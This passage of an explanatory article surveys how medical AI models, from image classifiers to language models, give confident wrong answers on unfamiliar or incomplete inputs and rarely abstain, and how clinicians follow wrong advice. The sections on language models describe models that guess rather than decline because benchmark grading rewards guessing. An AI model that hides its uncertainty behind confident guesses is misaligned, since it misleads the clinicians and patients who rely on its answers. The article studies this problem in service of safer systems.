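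The model was about as confident that these growths were melanomas as it was about real melanomas. The difference was not statistically significant for actinic keratoses (P = 0.754) or seborrheic keratoses (P = 0.480). A high P value does not prove that two groups are equal, and 132 images is a small sample, but any difference was too small to be of much use.

Confidence on both kinds of keratosis was lower than on moles, as it should be, but this does not yield a good rule for abstaining. A confidence threshold low enough to accept most melanomas would also accept most keratoses. Raising it enough to reject the keratoses would also reject the melanomas, leaving a melanoma detector that gives predictions mainly for ordinary moles.

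Young and colleagues also trained versions of the model to abstain on difficult cases, using the gambler's loss, which treats each prediction as a bet and lets the network hold back part of its stake. These versions were no better than the ordinary ones at choosing which cases to answer, and they rejected keratoses no more often than melanomas. This is not very surprising, since the network could learn from its training images only which melanomas and moles were hard to classify.

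Unfamiliar photographs of familiar diseases also led to overconfident errors. One test set contained photographs of 101 lesions that doctors had referred for remote diagnosis, and nobody had selected the pictures for quality. All the lesions were melanomas or moles, so the correct diagnosis was always among the model's options. After calibration on other data, the model's expected accuracy was 90.7%, but its actual accuracy was 77.2%. Even on a set of 100 hand-picked, high-quality images, its eighth most confident prediction was wrong. Its predictions also varied between photographs of the same lesion. Of the 79 referred lesions with more than one picture, 24 received a melanoma prediction from one picture but not from another.

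These were 2021 models with only two classes, and newer ones are often better calibrated, but closed lists of diagnoses are still common. In *Classification Performance of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Common Skin Lesions* (November 2026), Lee, Kim and colleagues tested a classifier for emergency departments that can return only hives, shingles or cellulitis, a bacterial skin infection. It classified 96 of 100 images correctly at a hospital that had supplied no training data. It assigned its four wrong answers probabilities of 0.69, 0.73, 0.97 and 1.00. Having a person review every image with a probability below 0.80 would have referred six patients and caught two of the four errors.

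The 96% is a good result for patients who have one of the three diseases. The researchers found their images by searching hospital records for those diagnoses, so the test included no images of other conditions, and they did not record how many patients had come in with other skin problems. Emergency departments also treat insect bites, drug rashes and many rarer diseases, and the 96% does not measure how confident the model would be about those.

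### Liver tumours: a blank output and a marked spleen

A segmentation model outlines a structure in a scan, such as a tumour. It gives each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) a probability of being tumour and marks the voxels above 0.5. When it misses a tumour completely, it has marked either nothing or something else.

Kutlu, Çolak and Akbulut (2026), in *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, compared both kinds of failure. They trained three models on CT scans of 103 liver cancer patients, all of whom had received a treatment that blocks the tumour's blood supply and can leave an oily contrast agent in the tumour. The test scans came from two public collections, LiTS with 118 scans and 3D-IRCADb with 15. Their tumours were mostly untreated and much smaller. The median tumour volume per patient was 108.5 mL in the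 training data and 16.6 mL in LiTS, and the volume was below 5 mL in 1.9% of the training cases and 31.4% of the LiTS cases.

The Dice score measures how well the marked region matches the tumour an expert outlined. It is twice the volume of the overlap divided by the sum of the two volumes, so it is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap.

| | nnU-Net (convolutional) | U-Mamba (state-space) | SwinUNETR (transformer) |
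|---|---|---|---|
| Mean Dice on held-out scans from the training collection | 0.685 | 0.662 | 0.479 |
| Mean Dice on LiTS | 0.366 | 0.354 | 0.222 |
| LiTS scans with no overlap, out of 118 | 34 | 37 | 26 |
| Scans with nothing marked | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Highest tumour probability in failed scans, on average | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.98 |

On the smaller collection, the last row would read 0.46, 0.28 and 0.98.

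Of the three models, SwinUNETR missed the tumour completely in the fewest scans, but its failures are more dangerous. In one scan with a 127 mL tumour, it marked a region more than six times that size, over the spleen, with a top probability of 0.999. In another, all three models missed a 0.3 mL tumour. The other two marked nothing, but SwinUNETR confidently marked healthy liver. A rule that refers low-confidence scans to a radiologist would catch the blank outputs but miss both of SwinUNETR's errors. A radiologist looking at the image would notice a tumour outlined in the spleen, but a false mark inside the liver is harder to recognise as an error. Software that uses only the tumour volume to plan treatment or measure response would not catch either error.

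The highest probability in a scan is a crude measure, because one of the scan's millions of voxels may get a high value by chance. More detailed figures also suggest that SwinUNETR's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. On the smaller collection, about 6% of the voxels it gave a tumour probability of 0.05 were tumour, and the share was about the same for voxels it gave 0.90. In a separate test of a single SwinUNETR network, mean confidence in the marked regions was 0.82 for complete failures and 0.85 for the rest.

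The low averages for the other two models, 0.41 and 0.44, could still include some very confident errors. In more than half of these models' complete failures, the model marked nothing, which by definition means its highest probability was below 0.5. In the other 12 nnU-Net failures and 17 U-Mamba failures, the model marked the wrong place, so at least one voxel was above 0.5.

A blank output looks the same as the correct output for a healthy liver, so it counts as abstention only if the software treats it as a referral. Every scan in this study contained a tumour, so a blank output was always a mistake and the researchers could count it as a sign of failure. In a clinic where many patients have no tumour, referring every patient with a blank output would mean referring most of the healthy ones too.

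In the study, confidence was still useful for two of the models. When Kutlu and colleagues set aside the 30% of LiTS scans with the lowest nnU-Net confidence, complete failures among the remaining scans fell from 28.8% to 7.2%. Most of the scans set aside were blanks, and their median tumour volume was 1.9 mL, so the radiologist would have to review the small tumours that the model could not find. For SwinUNETR, the same procedure reduced complete failures only from 22.0% to 15.7%. Its confidence also shifted between collections. A threshold chosen to keep 70% of scans on 3D-IRCADb kept only 40.7% on LiTS, compared with 78.0% for nnU-Net's equivalent threshold.

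These results do not show that transformers are overconfident and convolutional networks are not, because SwinUNETR had a different training procedure from the others and transformers usually need more data than 103 patients can provide. Starting from weights pretrained on 5,050 CT scans did not make SwinUNETR's failures less confident, but the researchers did not test longer training.

### Chest X-rays from another hospital

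The most common unfamiliar input is probably an ordinary disease in a scan from a hospital that did not supply training data. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two convolutional networks on chest X-rays from Stanford to detect pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall, and pleural effusion, which is fluid in the same space. The networks were less accurate on X-rays from a Boston hospital, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.86, compared with 0.91 to 0.94 at Stanford.

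A yes-or-no answer always has a confidence of at least 0.5. In Boston, the average confidence of the wrong answers was between 0.70 and 0.83, depending on the network and the disease. The researchers then applied temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant, and used 202 Stanford images to choose the constant. Both networks looked underconfident on those images, so the constant came out below 1, which made every answer more confident, right or wrong. The average confidence of the wrong answers in Boston rose to between 0.74 and 0.86, while the expected calibration error hardly changed.

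One of the networks had a calibration error of 0.022 for pneumothorax in Boston, but its average confidence when it was wrong about that disease was 0.83. Both figures are possible because only 5.9% of the Boston images showed pneumothorax. A network can be well calibrated overall and still be confident each time it misses the disease, like the model that calls every lesion "nevus, 80%". When a disease is rare, high confidence on errors therefore doesn't prove that a network is overconfident, and a low calibration error doesn't protect the few patients who have the disease.

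The other network, a DenseNet, gave a pneumothorax probability of at least 0.9 to eight X-rays that did not show the condition. Saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction, highlighted the upper right lung in all eight, and in 15 of the 18 cases where the network was confident and correct. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the network learned where pneumothorax tends to appear at Stanford, where doctors may often cause it by inserting a catheter on the right side. They regard the evidence as only suggestive. If they are right, the network's confidence came from a local medical practice that did not carry over to Boston.

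A model can also fail at a new hospital because its scores shift past a fixed threshold. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two models on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. At the NIH, their convolutional network detected 42% of cases of edema, or fluid in the lungs. At Stanford it detected one case out of 121 (0.8%), and the second model, a vision transformer, detected none. Both could still rank X-rays with edema above those without it fairly well. The convolutional network's AUROC for edema, which measures this ranking, was above 0.82, but almost all the scores had dropped below the threshold chosen at the NIH. A hospital that reported only AUROC would have missed the problem, and a doctor using the model would have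 seen ordinary negative results.

Chapagai and colleagues looked for a signal that could warn of individual errors. Confidence, measured as the distance between a score and the threshold, was only a weak guide to which positive findings were wrong, with AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.69. In Hanoi, 57% of the convolutional network's positive findings were false. Keeping only the half of these findings with scores farthest from the threshold reduced that to 42%, which is still hardly a safe level.

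Saliency maps helped even less. Developers often show them beside a prediction to help the reader notice when a model has relied on the wrong part of the image. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and added this to the confidence signal, but it never raised the AUROC by more than about 0.01. It made error detection worse for the convolutional network in Hanoi, because more concentrated maps went with wrong findings at the NIH but with correct ones in Hanoi.

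### An apple read as a breast implant

Newer radiology models that write free text instead of choosing from a fixed list can still misidentify an unfamiliar object rather than call it unknown. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that the company Harrison.ai ran on its own model, which was trained on about 6.5 million studies and drafts X-ray reports and answers questions about them. The researchers used an image generator to make a realistic chest X-ray with an apple in it. The model treated the picture as genuine and reported the apple as a left breast prosthesis. When the researchers challenged this answer, the model repeated it with high confidence.

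The company calls the error reasonable because the apple looks somewhat like an implant on the image. That is fair, but the error is no less dangerous, since a doctor is more likely to believe a plausible mistake than an absurd one. Classifiers also mistake unknown objects for the most similar thing they were trained on, and Mall and colleagues concede that no confidence signal can fully remove this problem.

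The model's experimental confidence score combines several internal signals, such as how widely its attention is spread over the input, and is not a calibrated probability. The researchers showed the model Wilhelm Röntgen's X-ray of a hand from the 1890s and asked a question outside its usual subject. The model answered correctly with a score of 0.76, compared with 0.79 to 0.84 in examples with ordinary X-rays. Such a small drop on a single image is at most weak evidence that the score falls on unfamiliar inputs. The company also uses a separate check to reject unfamiliar inputs before the model reports on them.

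The heatmap for the fake X-ray was centred on the apple, so the model had relied on the right object but misnamed it. On a public set of real chest X-rays, the model's attention fell on the correct region in 90.2% of cases, but only 61.2% of its answers were right. A well-placed heatmap is therefore poor evidence that the finding is correct.

One synthetic apple does not show how often such errors would occur in practice, and regulators have not cleared this model for clinical use. The apple is still a counterexample to the hope that enough medical training data will eliminate the problem.

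Inputs of the wrong type are easier to stop. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), from the medical AI company VUNO, warns that photographs of the outside of the eye or even chest X-rays can end up in software for retinal images, which may still return a disease probability. A simple filter based on features such as a round image and dark corners recognised retinal photographs almost perfectly. The test was easy, since the paper lists the same sources of skin photographs and bowel endoscopy images for both training and outside testing. More importantly, this filter would let through a retinal photograph of an unfamiliar disease, because that image is also round with dark corners.

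### Models that predict risk

Models that use patient records have the same weakness. Three Dutch hospitals each use a model, built on their own records, to estimate the chance that a patient leaving intensive care will return or die within seven days. Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025), in *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, retrained these models and tested each one on the other hospitals' past patients, deliberately without recalibration. Among heart surgery patients at Amsterdam University Medical Center, 2.2% returned or died. The model from Maasstad Ziekenhuis, which performs no heart surgery, predicted an average risk of 6.0% for these patients, and the model from the third hospital, OLVG, predicted 8.5%.

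The OLVG result is surprising because that hospital treats many heart surgery patients. Its model ranked such patients by risk better than Maasstad's did, with an AUROC of 75.6% against 70.9%, but its probabilities were further off. A model can therefore give badly wrong risks at another hospital even for a type of patient that is well represented in its training data.

The Maasstad model also underestimated the risk for some patients. Among OLVG's patients who had not had heart surgery, it predicted that 6.7% would return or die, but 10.8% did. Doctors relying on an underestimate could move a patient to an ordinary ward too early, while an overestimate could lead them to keep a patient in intensive care longer than necessary.

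Dam and colleagues also gave each patient an unfamiliarity score. They trained a network to compress and then reconstruct patient records, and a poor reconstruction meant the patient was unlike those in its training data. All the prediction models did worse on the 1% of patients with the highest scores. Below that level the score was less informative, since the models from outside Amsterdam performed roughly the same as the score rose.

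*Early individualized risk prediction using clinical data for children* describes models that were trained on Vietnamese children with dengue, a mosquito-borne infection, and then used to predict which Thai children would develop dangerous shock. The predictions were too extreme. This is usually measured by the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread out by the right amount and below 1 when they are too close to 0% and 100%. A simple regression model had a slope of 0.53. Going by the slope alone, a predicted risk of 5% would correspond to a real risk of about 17%, and a predicted risk of 95% to about 83%. Underestimating risk is the more worrying error here, because doctors might send home a child with a predicted risk of 5%.

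The same model raised fewer false alarms than the World Health Organization's warning signs (13% against 47%), but it missed more of the children who went into shock (26% against 6%). A neural network trained on the same data had a slope of 0.91, so the change of country did not affect every model equally.

Overconfidence can also be limited to one kind of answer. *Enhancing decision-making in glioblastoma surgery through an explainable human-AI collaboration* describes a model that predicts how much of a brain tumour surgeons can remove. On 174 patients from outside its training data, the model was overconfident when it predicted complete removal and tended to underpredict less complete outcomes. Both errors are optimistic, and they might lead a surgeon to weigh the risks of an operation differently.

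### Harm to patients

None of these studies documents a patient being injured because of a confident wrong output, and the harms are inferred from test sets. A keratosis confidently labeled "melanoma" could lead to an unnecessary biopsy, and Young and colleagues also warn of false reassurance when an image shows a disease the model was not trained on. A missed edema could delay treatment. These harms are plausible, but each depends on a clinician seeing the output, believing it and acting on it, which tests on stored images cannot measure.

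The evidence closest to everyday care concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals use the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts the condition from patient records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* evaluated it on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 and varied considerably between institutions. It produced a great many alerts, and only a small share were correct. This is a measured burden on hospital staff, but not evidence that the alerts hurt patients. AUROC and alert counts also do not measure how confident the model was when it missed a case.

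Such studies are still uncommon. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a systematic review of models for sepsis patients in intensive care, found that fewer than half of the studies it covered had tested their model on outside data and that prospective evaluation was rare.

The lack of documented injuries is weak evidence of safety, because failures that trigger no alert are hard to count. A false sepsis alert interrupts someone and leaves a record, but a confident, wrong "no edema" looks like any correct negative result. Clinicians discover the error only if someone later rereads the X-ray or the patient gets worse.

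## How language models answer medical questions they should decline

A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time instead of choosing from a fixed list of diagnoses. It can therefore always write "I don't know", while the melanoma-or-nevus classifier had no way to return "neither". The language model still applies a softmax at each step, but over its vocabulary. It will usually write "I don't know" only if training has made those words more probable than a diagnosis.

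A language model's training often doesn't cover the medical question it is asked. In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026), the researcher Maximin Lange recalls models giving fluent recommendations for patients whose circumstances were absent from the training data, with the same numerical confidence as for a textbook case. Lange is reporting an impression, but several groups have measured how models behave when they should decline to answer.

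### Unfamiliar, unanswerable and incomplete questions

A question about a disease that doctors first described last month is unfamiliar, because it has an answer that the model cannot have learned. "Which antibiotic works best against influenza?" is unanswerable, because antibiotics don't work on viruses such as influenza, so a good reply corrects the mistake. "How much paracetamol can I give my daughter?" is incomplete. A pharmacist could answer it after learning her age and weight, so the right reply is to ask for them.

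Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not flag the paracetamol question, because models' training text contains many similar questions. It is also hard to tell whether a question is unfamiliar to a language model, since the training text is vast and companies seldom publish it. Most tests therefore use difficult or incomplete questions, and their results are more relevant to abstention in general than to unfamiliar inputs.

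AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues published in 2025, covers several of these reasons at once. It includes questions with missing information and questions with false premises, according to *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026), and it draws on many subjects besides medicine. The main finding, stated in the AbstentionBench paper's subtitle, is that reasoning models fail on unanswerable questions. These models are trained to work through intermediate steps before they answer, and one might have expected those steps to expose a false premise or a missing fact.

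### Three confidence signals

Token probabilities come from the softmax. If a model writes an answer in three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.68. This product tends to fall as answers get longer, whether or not they are right, so researchers usually average the logarithms of the token probabilities, which here corresponds to 0.88 per token. Both figures measure how likely one wording was, but a correct diagnosis can have several. A model that divides its probability between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" appears uncertain even though the two terms mean the same thing.

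Stated confidence is a number that the model writes on request, such as "90%". The number is simply more generated text, and nothing forces it to match the share of answers that are correct. In a related method, researchers show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and compare the logits of the tokens "True" and "False":

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_True − z_False)))

Logits of 3 and 1 would give a probability of 0.88 that the answer is correct.

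Measuring agreement requires asking the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the sampling. Suppose ten replies consist of four "heart attack", four "myocardial infarction", one "MI" (its abbreviation) and one "pulmonary embolism". Entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, measures how scattered the replies are. Over the four wordings it is 1.19, not far below the maximum of ln 4, or 1.39, for an even split. Grouping the replies by meaning leaves nine against one, and the entropy falls to 0.33. Researchers call the grouped version semantic entropy. A model that makes the same mistake ten times has an entropy of zero, so, as Terven and colleagues note, agreement cannot expose a consistent error.

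*Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) compares such signals on five open models that answer questions about medical images. The table gives each signal's AUROC for ranking correct answers above wrong ones, where guessing scores 0.50.

| Signal | SLAKE (CT, MRI and X-ray) | GMAI-MMBench (many specialties) | PATH-VQA (pathology) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
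| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| "True" against "False" | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Confidence averaged over ten paraphrases and the original | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

None of these would help much in deciding which answers to show a doctor. Stated confidence was also badly calibrated, with an expected calibration error between 30 and 47 percentage points. The models were small by current standards and answered only 40% to 61% of questions correctly on average, so the leading commercial models may well do better.

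When the same researchers replaced the medical images with blank ones, the models lost about 61% of their correct answers. The correct answers that remained may not have been wild inventions, since some questions are easy to guess from their wording, but a radiologist would decline to read a blank scan. In another test, the researchers swapped in unrelated everyday photographs and looked at the answers that stayed the same. On GMAI-MMBench, only the "True" against "False" score was lower for these answers. The other signals did not indicate that the answers were unrelated to the patient's image.

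### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that models guess because training and grading reward it. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a mistake or an abstention. A model with a 20% chance of being right therefore averages 0.2 points by guessing and none by declining.

Counting only correct answers can have a large effect on how models rank. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the remaining 40. The other guesses and gets 10 of them right, so it scores 70% against 60%, despite giving 30 wrong answers. If the benchmark deducted a point for each wrong answer, the model that guesses would score 40 and the one that abstains would score 60.

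Terven and colleagues use a scoring rule that lets the examiner set how costly a mistake is. For a threshold τ between 0 and 1, a correct answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ and abstention earns nothing. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p(1 − τ) − (1 − p)τ = p − τ

so answering pays only when p is greater than τ. At τ = 0.85 a correct answer earns 0.15 and a mistake loses 0.85. A model with a 90% chance of being right should answer, for an expected gain of 0.05, while one with a 20% chance would lose 0.65 on average.

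Terven and colleagues tested whether better scoring would stop the guessing by using the rule as the training reward for Qwen3-14B, an open model, on short general-knowledge questions. They varied how the training compared the model's answers and which thresholds it used, but none of the changes brought a consistent gain. The experiment was small, with 504 training questions on a single machine, so it doesn't show that larger training runs would fail too.

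They had more success when they left the model unchanged and trained a separate selector to decide which of its answers to release. Compared with a calibrated version of the model's "True" against "False" score, the selector raised coverage on one set of questions from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among released answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set of questions, the selector scored worse than a system that always abstains. A penalty for mistakes can make abstaining the better choice for a model, but the model also needs a good estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct, and a selector that estimates this well on one kind of question may do so badly on another. Kalai and colleagues' argument is therefore more useful for explaining why models guess than for stopping them from guessing.

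### MedAbstain

The fullest test on medical questions is MedAbstain, which Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) describe in *Knowing When to Abstain*. They made four versions each of 1,007 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a collection based on medical licensing exams, and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private bank of clinical questions.

The first version was the original question. The second added an option to abstain at a random place in the list of answers. For the third, a language model listed the key facts in the question, picked the one whose absence would most hinder a correct answer, and rewrote the question without it. The fourth left out the same fact and included the option to abstain. In all four versions the original answer still counted as correct, so a model that abstained lost a mark for accuracy even when abstaining was sensible.

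Machcha and colleagues tested four GPT models from OpenAI and open models from the Llama, Phi, Qwen and Gemma families, which ranged from about half a billion to 32 billion parameters. They left out OpenAI's reasoning models because the company does not release their token probabilities. The table shows how some of the open models did on MedQA. The models answered without worked examples or step-by-step reasoning, and the accuracy columns come from the versions of the test with no option to abstain.

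| Model | Correct, full question | Correct, key fact removed | Abstained, full question | Abstained, key fact removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 56% | 3% | 4% |
| Phi-4 | 69% | 54% | 1% | 3% |
| MedGemma 4B (medical) | 53% | 45% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 61% | 48% | 13% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54% | 43% | 38% | 49% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 26% | 23% | 41% | 39% |

Removing the key fact lowered Phi-4's accuracy by about 15 points but made it abstain on only 2% more of the questions. The smallest model in the table abstained more often than any other on the full questions, and its abstention rate fell slightly when a fact was missing.

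A model can abstain often without being good at choosing which questions to decline. When Qwen2.5 7B could abstain on full questions, it did so on 38% of them, and the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 54% to 38%. It was right on 62% of the questions it still answered. Abstaining at random would have left that figure at 54%, so the model's choices were only modestly better than chance.

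A human check gave a similar result. Annotators reviewed 49 questions with a fact removed and judged that a clinician would decline, ask for more information or order tests in 38 of them. The Qwen models abstained on five of those 38. Machcha and colleagues conclude that the models often fail to abstain when they should but rarely abstain without need, because only two of their seven abstentions were unnecessary. But those two came from just 11 questions that a clinician could have answered, so the models abstained on 18% of the questions where it was unnecessary and 13% of those where it was appropriate. The numbers are too small to prove much, but they provide no evidence that the models were more likely to abstain when it was appropriate.

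#### What the option to abstain changed

MedAbstain mainly concludes that offering an explicit option to abstain increases abstention more than increasing model size or changing the prompt. Larger models did not abstain more reliably. Step-by-step reasoning made little difference, and a "thinking" mode in the Qwen models slightly reduced abstention. Machcha and colleagues note that this reduction is consistent with AbstentionBench.

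Worked examples also had little effect overall, which is some evidence against the view that models guess only because they have never seen abstention rewarded. About a quarter of the examples given for the questions with missing facts had "abstain" as the right answer. Phi-4's abstention rate on MedQA rose from 3% to 9%, but Qwen2.5 7B's fell from 49% to 22%.

The evidence for the abstention option itself is weaker than the conclusion suggests. A model in a multiple-choice test cannot abstain without such an option, so adding one was bound to increase abstention. Machcha and colleagues also rely on conformal prediction, which gives each question a set of plausible answers designed to contain the right one 90% of the time. Larger sets indicate more uncertainty, and across the models, adding the abstention option enlarged the sets more than removing a key fact did. But having one more option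 to choose from can enlarge the sets by itself. With step-by-step prompts, GPT-4.1 nano's average set on MedQA grew from exactly five options to exactly six because it now included the new option.

The stronger GPT models showed the opposite pattern when they answered without step-by-step reasoning or examples. GPT-4.1's average set on MedQA grew from 1.94 to 2.05 options when Machcha and colleagues added the option to abstain, and to 2.65 when they removed a fact instead. GPT-4o's averages rose in the same order. Sets should grow when information is missing, so these results suggest that the token probabilities of better models reflect missing information to some degree.

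The tables list an abstention rate of zero for every GPT model, but this may reflect how the researchers recorded the results, since the tables also list zero for versions where abstention was impossible and give no figure for the open models. The basic prompt may also have discouraged abstention, because it told models that one option was correct and to make their "best effort" to select it. A hospital that wants a model to decline should at least avoid such instructions.

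### Asking instead of answering

Language models also settle on a diagnosis too early, a failing that multiple-choice exams don't reveal. In a study published in *JAMA Network Open* in April 2026, Marc Succi of Harvard Medical School and colleagues tested 21 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies on 29 written patient cases. Each model went through the cases three times, covering five areas of clinical reasoning. Managed Healthcare Executive reports that the models were generally good at the final diagnosis but much weaker at the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions a doctor still considers possible as evidence comes in. Reasoning models did only slightly better.

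A differential diagnosis is a partial form of abstention, since it keeps several diagnoses open until the evidence supports one. A model that names the right disease at the end of a tidy case can still be dangerous earlier, when a doctor has to decide which tests to order. However, 29 cases is a small sample, and written cases are tidier than real ones.

Lange and colleagues developed BODHI, a framework that pushes models to hedge and to seek missing context. It raised the rate at which one model asked an appropriate clarifying question from less than 8% to 97%, and another's from zero to about 74%. These gains are far larger than those prompting achieved in MedAbstain, but the tasks differ because a model that can ask a question has a useful alternative to answering or abstaining. So far the researchers have tested BODHI only on written cases, and frequent questions would be a nuisance in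 a clinic if many were unnecessary.

### Radiology's Last Exam

One radiology test penalises confident mistakes directly. The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India built the first version from difficult cases, and that version measured only accuracy. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) compared models with four board-certified radiologists and four trainees. The radiologists were right 83% of the time, the trainees 45%, and the best model about 30%. Two months later, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Google's new model had reached 51%.

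RadLE 2.0 has 200 cases. Models rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 4 and may reply "I don't know". According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a correct answer at high confidence earns full points, a wrong one at high confidence loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. The maximum is 2,000 points, or 10 per case if all cases count equally. A model that answered every case at full confidence and got 60% right would score 400. If it instead replied "I don't know" on 60 of the 80 cases it got wrong, it would score 1,000 with the same number of correct diagnoses.

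Human experts had a combined score of 988.7, while the best of 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, with accuracy close to that of the experts, but its combined score was lower than Claude Fable 5's. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at recognising which cases to hand to a radiologist. Several models would have scored much better if they had abstained more often. Open models and models trained specifically for medicine were the worst at abstaining, since many of them attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence.

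Three different models came first on the three measures, which is good evidence that accuracy and the ability to abstain are separate skills. This also fits Kalai and colleagues' argument, because developers have mostly competed on accuracy. Developers can evidently change how often a model declines. The Decoder reports that Meta nearly halved Muse Spark 1.1's rate of made-up answers, largely because the model refused more often, while xAI's Grok 4.5 had more factual knowledge than its predecessor but also gave more false answers. The test's cases are deliberately hard, so the scores don't indicate how often a model would be wrong on an ordinary day's X-rays, and newer models have come out since.

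### Whether better accuracy makes abstention unnecessary

Abstention might seem unnecessary if models become accurate enough. The strongest support for this view is a study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, described in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). The company's MAI-DxO system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

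The design removes one of the main reasons to abstain, because a system that lacks a fact can ask for it. Asking is better for the patient than guessing or refusing. Outside a simulation, the fact may not be available, because the patient doesn't remember it or the hospital lacks the scanner, and the system still has to recognise that it doesn't have enough information to answer.

The comparison also suggests that referral is not always safer. Suppose the system declined 200 of the hardest cases and would have been right on half of them. If physicians were right on 36% of those cases, referral would produce 72 correct diagnoses instead of 100. Abstaining helps only if whoever takes over does better on the referred cases, which may require a specialist or another test.

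People can be overconfident too. *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success* (Guetta, 2026), a Hebrew article on the news site ynet, reports on a study by the University of Haifa, the Technion and Rambam hospital. Professionals in the study diagnosed difficult X-rays correctly about 37% of the time but remained very confident. If a hospital refers its hardest images to a single reader, that reader may therefore also be confident and wrong.

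A confidence signal is still necessary. At 83% accuracy, 170 of every 1,000 hard cases end in a wrong diagnosis, and a doctor can't tell which ones from the accuracy figure. A more accurate model should decline fewer cases. Under Terven and colleagues' rule, a model should never abstain if its chance of being right exceeds τ on every question. But an average above τ is not enough, because the chance can still be far lower for some group of patients.

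Models may even make more of the worst errors as their accuracy rises. *Model Scaling Diverges Clinical Accuracy and Safety in Radiology* (Yesil, 2026), a news summary, reports that larger clinical language models with more computing power were more accurate on average but also more likely to make confident errors that contradicted the evidence. A second summary, *Top AI Models Pass Clinical Checks but Retain Blindspots* (Yesil, 2026), describes a test on children's symptoms in which leading models were right almost every time, but their dangerous advice was concentrated in particular groups of questions. A model's overall accuracy does little to protect a parent who asks one of those questions, and the parent has no reason to doubt a model that has been right every time before.

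## How clinicians respond to a wrong answer and to an abstention

When the melanoma-or-nevus model is confidently wrong, a confidence threshold does not stop its answer from reaching the dermatologist. A false "melanoma" may lead to an unnecessary biopsy, but a false "nevus" on an unfamiliar skin cancer is more dangerous. A dermatologist who believes it sends the patient home, and treatment starts only after someone examines the lesion again or the cancer grows.

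When the model fails to abstain, only the dermatologist's judgement can catch the false "nevus" in time. Researchers have deliberately given clinicians wrong advice to test for automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

### Experiments with wrong advice

In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler, 2020), 302 raters from 41 countries chose among seven diagnoses for photographs of skin lesions, first alone and then after seeing a model's probability for each diagnosis. Just over half of the raters were board-certified dermatologists. Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. To test faulty advice, the researchers took cases where the model favoured the right diagnosis and swapped the probabilities so that a random wrong one came first. Among 155 raters, a median gain of 9.5 percentage points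 became a median loss of 6.3.

Tschandl and colleagues note that such faults could arise when a model is given images from outside its training domain, so this experiment approximates the effect of an unfamiliar input. The real danger may be greater, because a model's actual mistakes are often more plausible than a diagnosis picked at random.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) told 27 radiologists that an AI system was suggesting a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

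| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps include both the help from correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* also cautions that the system was simulated, so the figures do not carry over directly to practice. Few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time, but a good model can easily be wrong that often on one kind of unfamiliar case.

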